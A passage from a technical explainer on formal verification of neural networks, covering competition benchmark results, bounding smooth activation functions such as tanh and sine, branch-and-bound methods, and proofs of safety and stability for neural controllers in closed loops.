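A tool's score does not measure how far an auditor can trust its proofs. The organisers check counterexamples but not proofs, so a false "proved" loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox searches for the extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and answers "proved" if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer states that such answers are unsound, but SobolBox received full points for them on 115 ACAS Xu problems.

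### How large, and for what kind of property

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on benchmarks of very different sizes:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lsnc_relu (stability of a controller) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
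| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| cora (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| cifar100 (small images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| tinyimagenet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| vggnet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in this table has half a million times as many parameters as the smallest, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem on both. On the smallest network, 11 of the 13 tools proved nothing, but four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 properties on the largest.

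The kind of property explains much of this. Most of the image benchmarks ask about *local robustness*: does the network keep its answer for one particular picture if the pixels change slightly? Some of the vggnet16 problems let only a single pixel change. A benchmark for indoor robots, metaroom, asks whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. So few neurons switch within such a small set of inputs that a verifier can cope with a very large network. (The cifar100 results look worse than they would on randomly chosen pictures, because the proposers removed the ones that plain CROWN could already settle.)

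For a controller, the equivalent would be a proof that a small sensor error in one recorded state hardly changes the action. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show whether the action was right, and it doesn't apply to any other state. *Behavioural* properties, such as those of ACAS Xu, cover a whole class of situations. Property 1, for example, covers every encounter with a distant and much slower intruder, and the cersyve properties cover every state within the bounds of the model. These properties are closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the competition tests them on far smaller networks.

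The linearizenn benchmark lies in between. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and its proposers had approximated that network with a set of linear formulas, one for each part of the input space. For each problem, a tool must determine whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula. Nine tools proved this for 59 of the 60 problems and found a counterexample for the other. A person can therefore read a short list of formulas in place of the network and know how far the network may depart from them. As in Parameshwaran and Wang's work on steering by camera, the proofs cover only images that a second network can generate. In this benchmark, that network's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that vary the scenery.

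None of these control benchmarks has more than six inputs, which is few enough for a verifier to divide up the input space. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, has 17. Cutting each input's range in half would give 64 boxes for six inputs and 131,072 for 17. A GPU can bound that many, but cutting each range into quarters would give 17 billion. Splitting neurons avoids this growth only if the bounds leave few neurons unstable, and they may leave many unstable over a wide range of states. The largest behavioural problems in the competition come from aircraft maintenance, where networks of up to 262,000 parameters predict the remaining life of a component from 400 to 800 measurements. Some of the properties require the prediction to stay within an expected range whenever the measurements lie in given ranges, and seven tools solved all 62 problems. Many of the others vary only 2 to 16 measurements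 at a time, so a problem with many inputs is not necessarily hard if most of them stay fixed.

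## What changes when the activation functions are not piecewise linear?

The graph of tanh is curved, so a tanh neuron has no "on" and "off" states. No finite list of affine formulas describes a tanh network, and linear inequalities with on-off switches can't encode one exactly. Splitting a neuron's range also helps a verifier less than it does for ReLU, because each half of the tanh curve is closer to a straight line than the whole but still curved. The verifier may have to split the same neuron many more times.

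Inspection suffers less. For the network

u = W₃ tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

the chain rule gives the gain W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, as in a ReLU network, except that the diagonal matrices contain each neuron's slope, 1 − tanh²(z), instead of ones and zeros. An engineer can read this gain in the same way, but it is exact at only one state and drifts as the state moves, whereas a ReLU gain is exact throughout its region.

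### Is exact verification possible at all?

A complete verifier for ReLU networks always finishes eventually. For deep networks of sigmoid and tanh neurons, nobody knows whether a complete verifier can exist. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connected this question to one that the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about the real numbers is true if the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logic. He asked whether such an algorithm still exists when the statements may also contain e^x. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* listed this problem as open in April 2026.

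One direction of the connection is easy. The equation y = sigmoid(z) says the same as

(e^z + 1)·y = e^z

and tanh has a similar form. An algorithm for Tarski's problem could therefore verify any sigmoid or tanh network.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues had to express Tarski's statements as verification problems, although a network only adds, scales and applies its activation functions. They used a third function, NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1), and the identity

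sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x, for 0 < x < 1

The three terms on the left are ln x − ln(1 − x), −ln(1 + x) + ln(1 − x), and ln(1 + x), and everything except ln x cancels. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and an earlier theorem about the exponential function then completes the argument.

The equivalence therefore covers verifiers that accept all of these functions together. NLReLU is rare in practice, and Isac and colleagues left a proof without it to future work. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, they proved that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make exact verification decidable, but a negative answer would leave the matter open. They also cite a proof that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. According to *Verisig* (2018), it is also decidable for deeper sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture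 in number theory is true.

The theory of the reals with exponentials, sine and the constants π and log 2 is undecidable. A standard way to prove undecidability is to use unbounded sine to pick out the integers, since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. This argument doesn't apply to a sine controller with bounded inputs, which uses only a finite stretch of the curve.

What remains undecided for a controller is how to settle exact ties. Take the network

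F(x) = tanh(x) − 2 sigmoid(2x) + 1

which is zero for every x, because 2 sigmoid(2x) − 1 is another way to write tanh(x). The property F(x) ≤ 0 is true. A verifier that encloses each neuron separately will nevertheless get an upper bound slightly above zero on every interval, however small, and will go on splitting forever. It can prove F(x) ≤ 0.001 without difficulty.

If a property holds with some margin, the proof will end, because the enclosure error on small enough boxes is less than that margin and finitely many such boxes cover a bounded set of inputs. If an input violates the property by some margin, a fine enough search will find a violation. The proof and the search can both run forever only when the margin is exactly zero, and an engineer can usually avoid this by adding a small tolerance to the requirement.

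When verification allows a tolerance, its worst-case difficulty is again like that for ReLU. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that this "robust" form is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It also cites results by Wurm that exact verification for several other functions, including the Gaussian e^(−z²) and arctan, is at least as hard as solving systems of polynomial inequalities over the reals.

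### Straight lines around a curve

Bound propagation needs only a line below each activation function and a line above it, so it works for tanh as well as for ReLU. The slope of tanh increases up to z = 0 and decreases afterwards. To the right of zero, the curve therefore lies above any chord (the segment joining two of its points) and below any tangent, and to the left of zero the order is reversed.

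Take a neuron whose weighted sum z lies between 0 and 2. The chord joins (0, 0) to (2, 0.964), and the tangent at z = 1 has slope 1 − tanh²(1) = 0.420. Together they give

0.482z ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.342 + 0.420z

The lines are furthest apart at z = 0, where the gap is 0.342. If the verifier splits the range at z = 1 and draws new lines for each half, with tangents touching the curve at the midpoints, the largest gap drops to 0.094. Halving a short range cuts the gap to about a quarter, so splitting works even though the function never becomes linear on any piece.

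When the range includes zero, the chord may not be a bound. Between −1 and 2, for example, it crosses the curve, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. An upper line must instead touch the curve to the right of zero without falling below it at z = −1, which holds for any point of contact from about z = 0.46 onwards. A line that touches at 0.46 also meets the curve at z = −1 but is 0.72 too high at z = 2, while one that touches at 2 is 1.51 too high at z = −1. The best choice depends on the rest of the network, so the verifier can tune the point of contact by gradient ascent, as it tunes the slope α for ReLU. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) develops tunable upper and lower lines for the sigmoid.

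S-shaped functions also have advantages for verification. Tanh rises only from 0.995 to 0.9999 between z = 3 and z = 5, so a constant approximates it almost exactly there, and a neuron saturated in this way adds almost as little error as a stable ReLU neuron. Tanh's output also stays between −1 and 1 however wide its input range is, whereas the error of a ReLU relaxation grows with the range.

### Sine and sign

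Li and colleagues describe the same construction for sine. Between 0 and π the curve bends downwards, so a chord bounds it from below and a tangent from above. Between −π and 0 the roles swap, and a range that includes zero needs two tangents. The bounds become poor when the range is wide:

| Range of z | Lower line | Upper line | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.841z | 0.041 + 0.878z | 0.08 |
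| 0 to π | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 4π | −1 | 1 | 2 |

No choice of lines can give tight bounds across the whole range in the last row. The range contains two peaks and two troughs. An upper line that stays above both peaks is at least 1 everywhere between them, and a lower line that stays below both troughs is at most −1 everywhere between them. Where these two intervals overlap, the bounds are no tighter than −1 and 1, which hold for any input, so the connection between z and the output is lost.

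Large weights make a sine neuron harder to verify because they widen the range of its input sum, and a range of width w contains about w/π turning points. If a neuron computes sin(10x) for x between 0 and 1, its sum covers a range of width 10 and passes three turning points. The verifier has to split that range into several parts before the bounding lines carry much information about x.

The sign function, which outputs −1 for negative sums and 1 otherwise, poses the opposite difficulty. It is constant in each of its two cases, so splitting the neuron leaves no approximation error, as with ReLU. But if a verifier splits the inputs instead, every box that contains the jump leaves a gap of 2 between the neuron's lower and upper bounds, however small the box is. The argument about margins relied on small boxes having small errors, so it fails for sign neurons unless the verifier splits the neurons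 themselves.

### Where to split a smooth neuron

A ReLU has one sensible splitting point, at zero, so a verifier only has to choose which neuron to split. For other functions, it also has to choose the point. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method for doing this that is now part of α,β-CROWN.

GenBaB splits a neuron's input range at the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. The midpoint is often a worse choice. If the input to a tanh neuron lies between 0 and 10, for example, a split at 5 leaves nearly all of the bend in the left half, while the right half was practically flat already. GenBaB computes the split points for a grid of possible ranges before verification starts and stores them in a table. Building the table took 49 seconds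 for a sigmoid network and 112 seconds for a sine network, and the table can be reused for every property later verified on that network.

To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound. A full bounding pass for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB recomputes only the lines that the split changes, then carries the result directly to the network's inputs using linear bounds saved during the first pass. An older rule for ReLU networks stops just before the neuron and ignores the remaining terms.

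GenBaB also handles products of two variables, which occur in some network architectures and in many plant models. The bounds for a product come from simple algebra. If x ≥ a and y ≥ b, then (x − a)(y − b) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

The other ends of the ranges give a second lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way. Splitting either variable's range tightens these bounds.

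Shi and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with four layers of 100 neurons. They asked whether each network keeps its answer when every pixel may change by 1/255, with a limit of 300 seconds. For each network they removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve and those for which they found a counterexample, and kept 100 of the rest. The table shows how many α,β-CROWN proved as they added the parts of GenBaB:

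| Activation function | No splitting | Older rule, split at midpoint | New choice of neuron | New choice of neuron and point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Choosing the right neuron mattered more than choosing the right point, especially for sine. The rows can't be used to rank the functions by difficulty, because each network had its own filtered set of problems. Network size still limits the method. With 500 neurons per layer instead of 100, it proved 22 problems for the sine network, 24 for the sigmoid network and 39 for the GELU network.

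Shi and colleagues also noticed that an earlier paper had reported proofs for 96 out of 100 properties of a sigmoid network for handwritten digits. An attack had found counterexamples to eight of the 100 properties, so at least four of those proofs must have been wrong.

### Curved enclosures and nonlinear solvers

Straight lines are not the only option. A Taylor model encloses a function between two copies of a polynomial, one shifted up and one shifted down. For z between −0.5 and 0.5,

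tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + r, with r between −0.004 and 0.004

Two parallel lines with the slope of the chord would need an error term of ±0.014 on the same range. A polynomial zonotope applies this idea to sets, by allowing powers and products of a zonotope's unknowns e₁, e₂ and so on. If z = 0.5e₁, the formula above becomes

tanh(z) = 0.5e₁ − 0.042e₁³ + 0.004e₂

so the enclosure remains tied to e₁, and through it to the original input. The price is complexity. A cubic inside a cubic has degree nine, so after a few layers a tool has to drop the higher terms and widen the error term to compensate. Among the tools that Sasaki and colleagues describe, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use linear bounds and zonotopes there and keep Taylor models for the plant.

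*Verisig* models the network as a dynamical system, like the plant it controls. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation dy/dz = y(1 − y), so a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations can process sigmoid neurons without special bounds. This doesn't work for every activation function, because a suitable differential equation may not be available.

General-purpose solvers such as dReal accept formulas with exponentials and sines directly. An engineer describes a violation as a formula, and dReal discards boxes of inputs that can't contain one, splitting the others until they are very small. It returns either a proof that no violation exists or a small box in which one would exist if every constraint were loosened by a chosen amount δ. The second answer may be a false alarm, but allowing it makes the problem decidable because the solver can stop at borderline cases.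 Li and colleagues argue that such solvers scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware, and that α,β-CROWN can handle many of the same formulas much faster on a GPU.

### Activation functions that the network learns

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), training shapes the activation functions as well as the weights. Each function is a curve, such as a spline (polynomial pieces joined smoothly) or a sum of Gaussian bumps, and they can all differ. A verifier therefore can't rely on bounds worked out in advance for a known function.

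Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, return to straight pieces. They replace each curve by a chain of line segments plus an error term, and prove that the error of the whole network is at most

S₁e₁ + S₂e₂ + … + S_N e_N

where eᵢ is the largest error of the i-th chain and Sᵢ measures how strongly an error at that point can affect the output. To see where Sᵢ comes from, suppose the first curve feeds the second through a weight w, and the second is never steeper than Λ. An error of e₁ in the first becomes at most |w|e₁ at the input of the second and Λ|w|e₁ at its output, where the second curve's own error e₂ is added. So S₁ = Λ|w| and S₂ = 1.

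This shows where extra segments are worth having. Say that S₁ is 10 and that a chain of k segments has an error of 1/k². With five segments each, the bound is 10/25 + 1/25 = 0.44. With seven for the first curve and three for the second, it is 10/49 + 1/9, or about 0.32, for the same total. The method works as follows:

1. For each curve and each number of segments, find the breakpoints that give the smallest error.
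2. Compute the sensitivities Sᵢ layer by layer.
3. Distribute a fixed total number of segments so that the error bound is as small as possible. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a limited space.
4. Write each chain as a sum of ReLUs and solve the resulting mixed-integer program, with one extra variable per curve for its error.

The toy controller from earlier is already such a sum, with breakpoints at 0 and 1.

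Schwartz and colleagues compared this optimised allocation with giving every curve the same number of segments, on 13 networks with 20 to about 22,000 parameters. With an average of five segments per curve, the optimised allocation gave tighter output bounds on ten networks, tied on one and was looser on two. On the largest network, a weather model whose inputs could each vary by 0.01 in either direction, it reduced the width of the bounds from 0.715 to 0.511.

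These bounds are still loose. Letting the inputs vary ten times as much widened the weather model's bounds only from 0.511 to 0.691, and most of the other networks behaved similarly. Most of the width therefore seems to come from the approximation rather than real variation in the output. A larger network, with 53,200 parameters, exceeded the 1,000-second limit for all but the smallest numbers of segments. The implementation also measures each curve's error at 1,000 grid points and omits the correction for error between them, which Schwartz and colleagues found negligible in the cases they examined. An auditor who needs a strict proof would have to restore that correction.

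### What the tools have proved

The competition benchmark ml4acopf combines ReLU, sigmoid, sine, products and squares across a network and the properties it must satisfy. The network receives the electricity demand at different points of a grid and returns a plan for the power plants. The properties require the plan to respect physical limits, such as the balance between supply and demand.

The 2023 version had 23 problems. Shi and colleagues found a counterexample to one and proved the other 22 with GenBaB. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 16. When allowed to split only ReLU neurons, it proved 18 with its usual rule for choosing neurons and 21 with the new rule. Five of the six problems that required splitting could be proved without splitting the smooth functions, so the piecewise-linear neurons can be the main obstacle in a mixed network.

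There is also some evidence from closed loops. The TORA benchmark in the report by Sasaki and colleagues is a cart on a spring, which a controller steadies by swinging a weight on an arm. It comes with three controllers, labelled ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The table shows how many seconds each tool needed for its proof:

| Tool | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 9.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
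| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| JuliaReach | 65.6 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| immrax | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Two of the three tools that verified all the controllers took longest on ReLU, but the controllers had different tasks, so these times don't fairly compare the activation functions. The ReLU controller has to keep the system within a box for 20 seconds, while the other two have to bring it to a target within 5 seconds. The ReLU problem also has twice as many control steps and a set of starting states about 400 times larger by volume. JuliaReach had to split that set into 240 boxes, but didn't need to split the sets for the other controllers. Immrax solved a variant that is easier to model, in which the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

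The activation labels are also uncertain. According to the benchmark's description, both smooth controllers have sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, whereas the CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach teams call one of them "ReLU/tanh". The times therefore can't be used to rank the activation functions, but they do show that a closed-loop proof is possible for a small controller with smooth neurons.

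## How is a controller verified together with the system it controls?

Put the toy controller in charge of a cart whose position changes by half the force at each step:

u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

x′ = x + 0.5u

The cart starts between x = 0 and x = 2, and there is a wall at x = −0.75. We already know that the controller never pushes harder than 2. This open-loop property isn't enough to keep the cart safe, because a push of 2 at x = 0 would send it through the wall to −1. The cart is safe only because the controller never pushes that hard when x is below 1. The plant matters too, as in the Pong example. If each push had twice the effect, the push of 2 at x = 1 would send the cart to −1.

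The exact answer is easy to find for the original plant. For x from 0 to 1, the force is −2x, which brings the cart to 0. For x from 1 to 2, the force is −2, which moves the cart to x − 1. After one step the cart is therefore between 0 and 1, and after two steps it is at 0, where it stays.

### How small errors grow

Larger loops don't allow such exact calculations, so a verifier encloses the reachable set one step at a time. The crudest way is to bound the network's output over the current set and then combine any action with any state. Here u lies between −2 and 0 and x between 0 and 2, so x + 0.5u lies between −1 and 2. The lower end combines the hardest push with the leftmost cart, which never happens. The next step starts from this larger set and repeats the mistake:

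| Step | True positions | Enclosure with u independent of x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 to 2 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 to 2 |

The enclosure is sound at every step, but it extends past the wall immediately and keeps growing. The error arises because the analysis does not track which action belongs to which state. A better open-loop verifier would not help, because the range from −2 to 0 is already the exact range of the network's output.

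Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this by keeping the lines that bound propagation produces. For x between 0 and 2, the neuron ReLU(x) is always on, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and x/2. This gives

−2x ≤ u ≤ −x

and substituting these lines into the plant before taking any range gives

0 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x

So x′ lies between 0 and 1, which is its exact range. When the plant has several state variables, the method bounds the next state in one direction at a time. It uses the upper line for each action that pushes the state in that direction and the lower line for each action that pushes it the opposite way. When combined with splitting the starting set, the method gave bounds five times tighter than those from an earlier method based on semidefinite programming (a slower kind of convex optimisation), in 1/150 of the time. Everett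 and colleagues also applied it to a system with 270 state variables.

The shape of the enclosure causes a separate error. Suppose a plant turns a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier stores only upright boxes. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

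A zonotope can turn with the set, and it also remembers part of the link between state and action. In the toy loop, write the start as x = 1 + e₁, with e₁ between −1 and 1. The usual zonotope enclosure of the second neuron then gives

x′ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂

which ranges from −0.5 to 1. That is looser than the lines above, but it doesn't reach the wall. It works because e₁ occurs in both the state and the action, so the two partly cancel.

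Nonlinear plants create products of such unknowns. For example, a vehicle's forward motion depends on its speed times the cosine of its heading, and both may be uncertain. A plain zonotope has to replace e₁e₂ with a new unknown, and so loses the product's dependence on the starting state. Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models keep the product. Taylor models can also describe a plant's continuous motion by a polynomial in the starting state and the elapsed time. CROWN-Reach inserts the network's linear bounds into this polynomial, so the result still depends on the starting state.

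### What the tools managed in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, several of which contain more than one problem. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The cruise control controller has 100 neurons, the quadrotor controller has 192 and the docking spacecraft controller has 512. The airplane controller has the most inputs, 12. The table leaves out the fourth tool, immrax, because it solved only the variants in which the controller acts continuously.

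| Task | Seconds covered | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 5 | 50 | proved | proved | proved |
| TORA (3 controllers) | 5–20 | 10–20 | 3 proved | 3 proved | 3 proved |
| Unicycle | 10 | 50 | proved | proved | proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 10 | 10 | 3 proved, 5 disproved | 3 proved, 5 disproved | 2 proved, 2 disproved |
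| Single pendulum | 1 | 20 | proved | proved | proved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 1 | 20 | unknown | proved | proved |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 0.4 | 20 | disproved | disproved | disproved |
| Airplane | 2 | 20 | disproved | disproved | disproved |
| Attitude control | 3 | 30 | proved | proved | proved |
| Quadrotor | 5 | 50 | proved | proved | unknown |
| Navigation (2 controllers) | 6 | 30 | 2 proved | 2 proved | 1 proved |
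| Spacecraft docking | 40 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |
| CartPole | 10 | 500 | proved for a smaller start | unknown | – |

(CROWN-Reach's results list an unsettled "balancing" task, which is apparently CartPole.)

Many of these proofs took a few seconds. The quadrotor, with 12 state variables, was harder to verify. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

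The collision avoidance task shows how much a verdict can depend on the plant. The controller advises a pilot, who may follow an advisory with more or less acceleration. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a collision if the pilot always picks the worst one.

Nobody solved the docking task as posed. The spacecraft must respect a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target:

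speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, although its simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear form of the property. The small margin probably matters too, since at the nearest corner of the starting set the speed limit is 0.403 and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. When the JuliaReach team halved the range of starting speeds, their tool found a proof in seven seconds.

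In CartPole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the pole must be upright and nearly still from the eighth second to the tenth. An enclosure therefore has to stay tight through 500 control steps. CORA's enclosure stayed tight after its developers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which left under 3% of the original volume (0.4⁴).

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out that making a controller act more often shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe, because every control step adds some approximation error. This happens even if the controller performs better at the higher frequency, as engineers usually expect.

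### Branch and bound on the whole loop

Until recently, tools used one of two approaches. Some computed the set of reachable states step by step, which is fast but loses precision. Others wrote the loop as a mixed-integer program, which is precise but slow and needs ReLU controllers. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the branch and bound of open-loop verifiers to the plant, the system being controlled. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, unrolls the loop into one graph, with a copy of the controller and the plant for every time step. It encloses each nonlinear function in the plant between two flat surfaces, as a verifier encloses a neuron between two lines, and can then carry bounds through the whole graph on a GPU.

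If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron's range, as open-loop verifiers do. It can also split a state variable's range at any time step, which tightens the enclosure of every plant function that uses the variable. To choose between these splits, it uses a gradient to estimate how much each would improve the final bound. By default, it stores a box after each step. If a box is too loose to prove the property, it recomputes that step with linear bounds that reach back to the start of the run.

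Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the benchmarks described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) and reused in the 2026 edition. CLIPPER solved 10, CORA eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach and two mixed-integer tools four each. In four of the 12 problems the property is false, and a tool only had to compute the reachable set to count as solving them. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the other eight and failed on the quadrotor and docking problems.

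CLIPPER was between 3.5 and about 1,000 times faster than the mixed-integer tools on the problems they support. On the unicycle problem, it took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 and 16,348 for the mixed-integer tools. Its advantage over CORA was less consistent. CORA took 13 seconds on the unicycle and produced the tightest final set on six problems, against two for CLIPPER, probably because CLIPPER stores boxes, which suffer from the rotation problem above, and these vehicles turn. In a separate test that gave each method 96 subproblems, allowing splits in the middle of a run made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

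These results don't carry over to the table above, because Akinwande and colleagues replaced each differential equation with a sequence of straight steps:

x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt

This is a different plant, so the verdict can change. Three tools proved the single pendulum's property for the continuous plant with a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. For the same network, the property is false in the version with straight steps, and also false if the controller acts continuously, as immrax assumes. An auditor therefore has to check which plant model and controller timing a proof used.

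### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers only the first five seconds does not rule out a failure later. For the toy loop, a simple argument covers all time. The starting positions form two cells, one from 0 to 1 and the other from just above 1 to 2. Every position in the second cell leads into the first, and every position in the first leads to 0, which is also in the first, so no run ever leaves the two cells.

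ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use such cells for the aircraft taxiing system, with a controller that acts continuously. As in the linearizenn benchmark, a linear formula with a proved error margin replaces the controller in each cell. A reachability tool then determines which cells the aircraft can enter next, treating the error as a disturbance. If the aircraft might leave the area in which the formula is valid, the researchers enlarge the area and repeat the calculation. They record the possible moves between cells as arrows on a map. To find every cell the aircraft can ever reach, they follow the arrows forwards from the starting cells until no new cell appears. Tracing the arrows backwards from the edge of the runway gives every cell that might be unsafe. The method suits this task because the aircraft has only two state variables, which keeps the number of cells manageable.

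A Lyapunov function avoids listing cells. It assigns each state a number V that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and that falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Recall the cart with position p and velocity v whose controller applies u = −2p − 3v around the resting point. Over one step, the plant and controller multiply 2p + v by exactly 0.9, and p + v by exactly 0.8. So take

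V = |2p + v| + |p + v|

which shrinks to at most 0.9 of its value at every step. If the cart starts at p = 0 with v = 1, it first drifts away, to p = 0.1. But V falls from 2 to 1.7, and after 50 steps it is below 1% of its original value.

This assumes that the cart stays where the controller's formula applies. Suppose the formula applies wherever |p| and |v| are at most 1. If V < 0.5, then |p| < 0.5 and |v| < 1. V never rises, so a cart that starts with V < 0.5 stays within those limits and comes to rest. Engineers call a set of starting states with this guarantee a region of attraction.

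Li and colleagues show how to put this argument to a network verifier. Write g(x) for the state that follows x in the closed loop. The verifier works on a box B, but the region of attraction, the part of B where V is below some level ρ, is not a box. They therefore ask it to prove, for every x in B, that at least one of these holds:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is still in B

where κ is a fixed fraction, such as 0.1. States with a high V satisfy the first condition, so they need no further check. From any other state, the loop leads to another state in B with a lower V, and the argument repeats forever. The controller, the plant and V can all be neural networks, since the verifier treats the whole expression as one function. It also doesn't matter how anyone found V, because a bad candidate simply fails the check.

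The check is hardest to pass near the resting point, where both sides of the inequality approach zero and even a small relaxation error can make it fail. For continuous-time plants, Li and colleagues exclude a small set around the resting point from the check and prove that every run enters that set and stays there. In a version for plants with disturbances, V stays below ρ as long as the disturbance adds at most κρ to V at each step. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 2, that limit is 0.2 per step.

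Safety needs less than stability, since the state may wander as long as it never enters a bad region. A barrier function h is zero or positive on the safe states and negative on the others. For a continuous-time plant, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh, wherever h ≥ 0

for some positive constant α. The closer the state comes to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the edge itself h can't fall at all. Let the toy controller act continuously on a cart that moves with velocity u, and take h(x) = x. Then h changes at rate u, which is never below −2x for positive x, so the condition holds with α = 2. A cart that starts at or to the right of 0 therefore never crosses to the left. But if the same controller holds each force for a full second, a cart at x = 1 moves to −1. The barrier proof covers only the controller that acts continuously.

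### Keeping a network inside a safe envelope

For many machines, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses these proofs in a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state instead of choosing one. A person can prove that every controller inside the envelope is safe for unlimited time by using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations.

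Take a car that approaches another one travelling at constant speed. Let d be the distance between them, v the speed at which it is closing, and B the strongest braking. The car can still avoid a crash only if

v² < 2Bd

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, it needs more than 10 metres. An envelope can permit full braking at all times, and any other acceleration only if the inequality will still hold when the controller next acts. If the inequality holds at the start, it continues to hold as long as the controller stays within the envelope.

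VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a property of the network alone. For every state that satisfies the inequality, the envelope must permit the network's action. Teuber and colleagues prove that if this open-loop property holds, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the closed loop. The verifier doesn't have to track the plant over time because the logical proof already covers the plant's behavior.

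The difficulty is that the property contains terms such as v², and combines its conditions with many ands and ors. The usual verifiers accept only linear inequalities in a simple arrangement. A second method, Mosaic, bridges the gap for piecewise-linear networks:

1. Enclose each nonlinear term between straight pieces.
2. Divide the inputs into regions so that each region gives one query in the standard form, and pass it to an ordinary verifier.
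3. If the verifier reports a counterexample, work out the linear region around it, where the network is a single affine formula.
4. Use a solver for polynomial inequalities to check whether that region contains a genuine violation or the straight pieces caused a false alarm.

Step 4 makes the method complete, and it is feasible because the solver handles only the inputs and one formula instead of hundreds of neurons. The division in step 2 matters just as much. For a collision avoidance system, simply expanding the logic could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, whereas Mosaic produced about 19,000.

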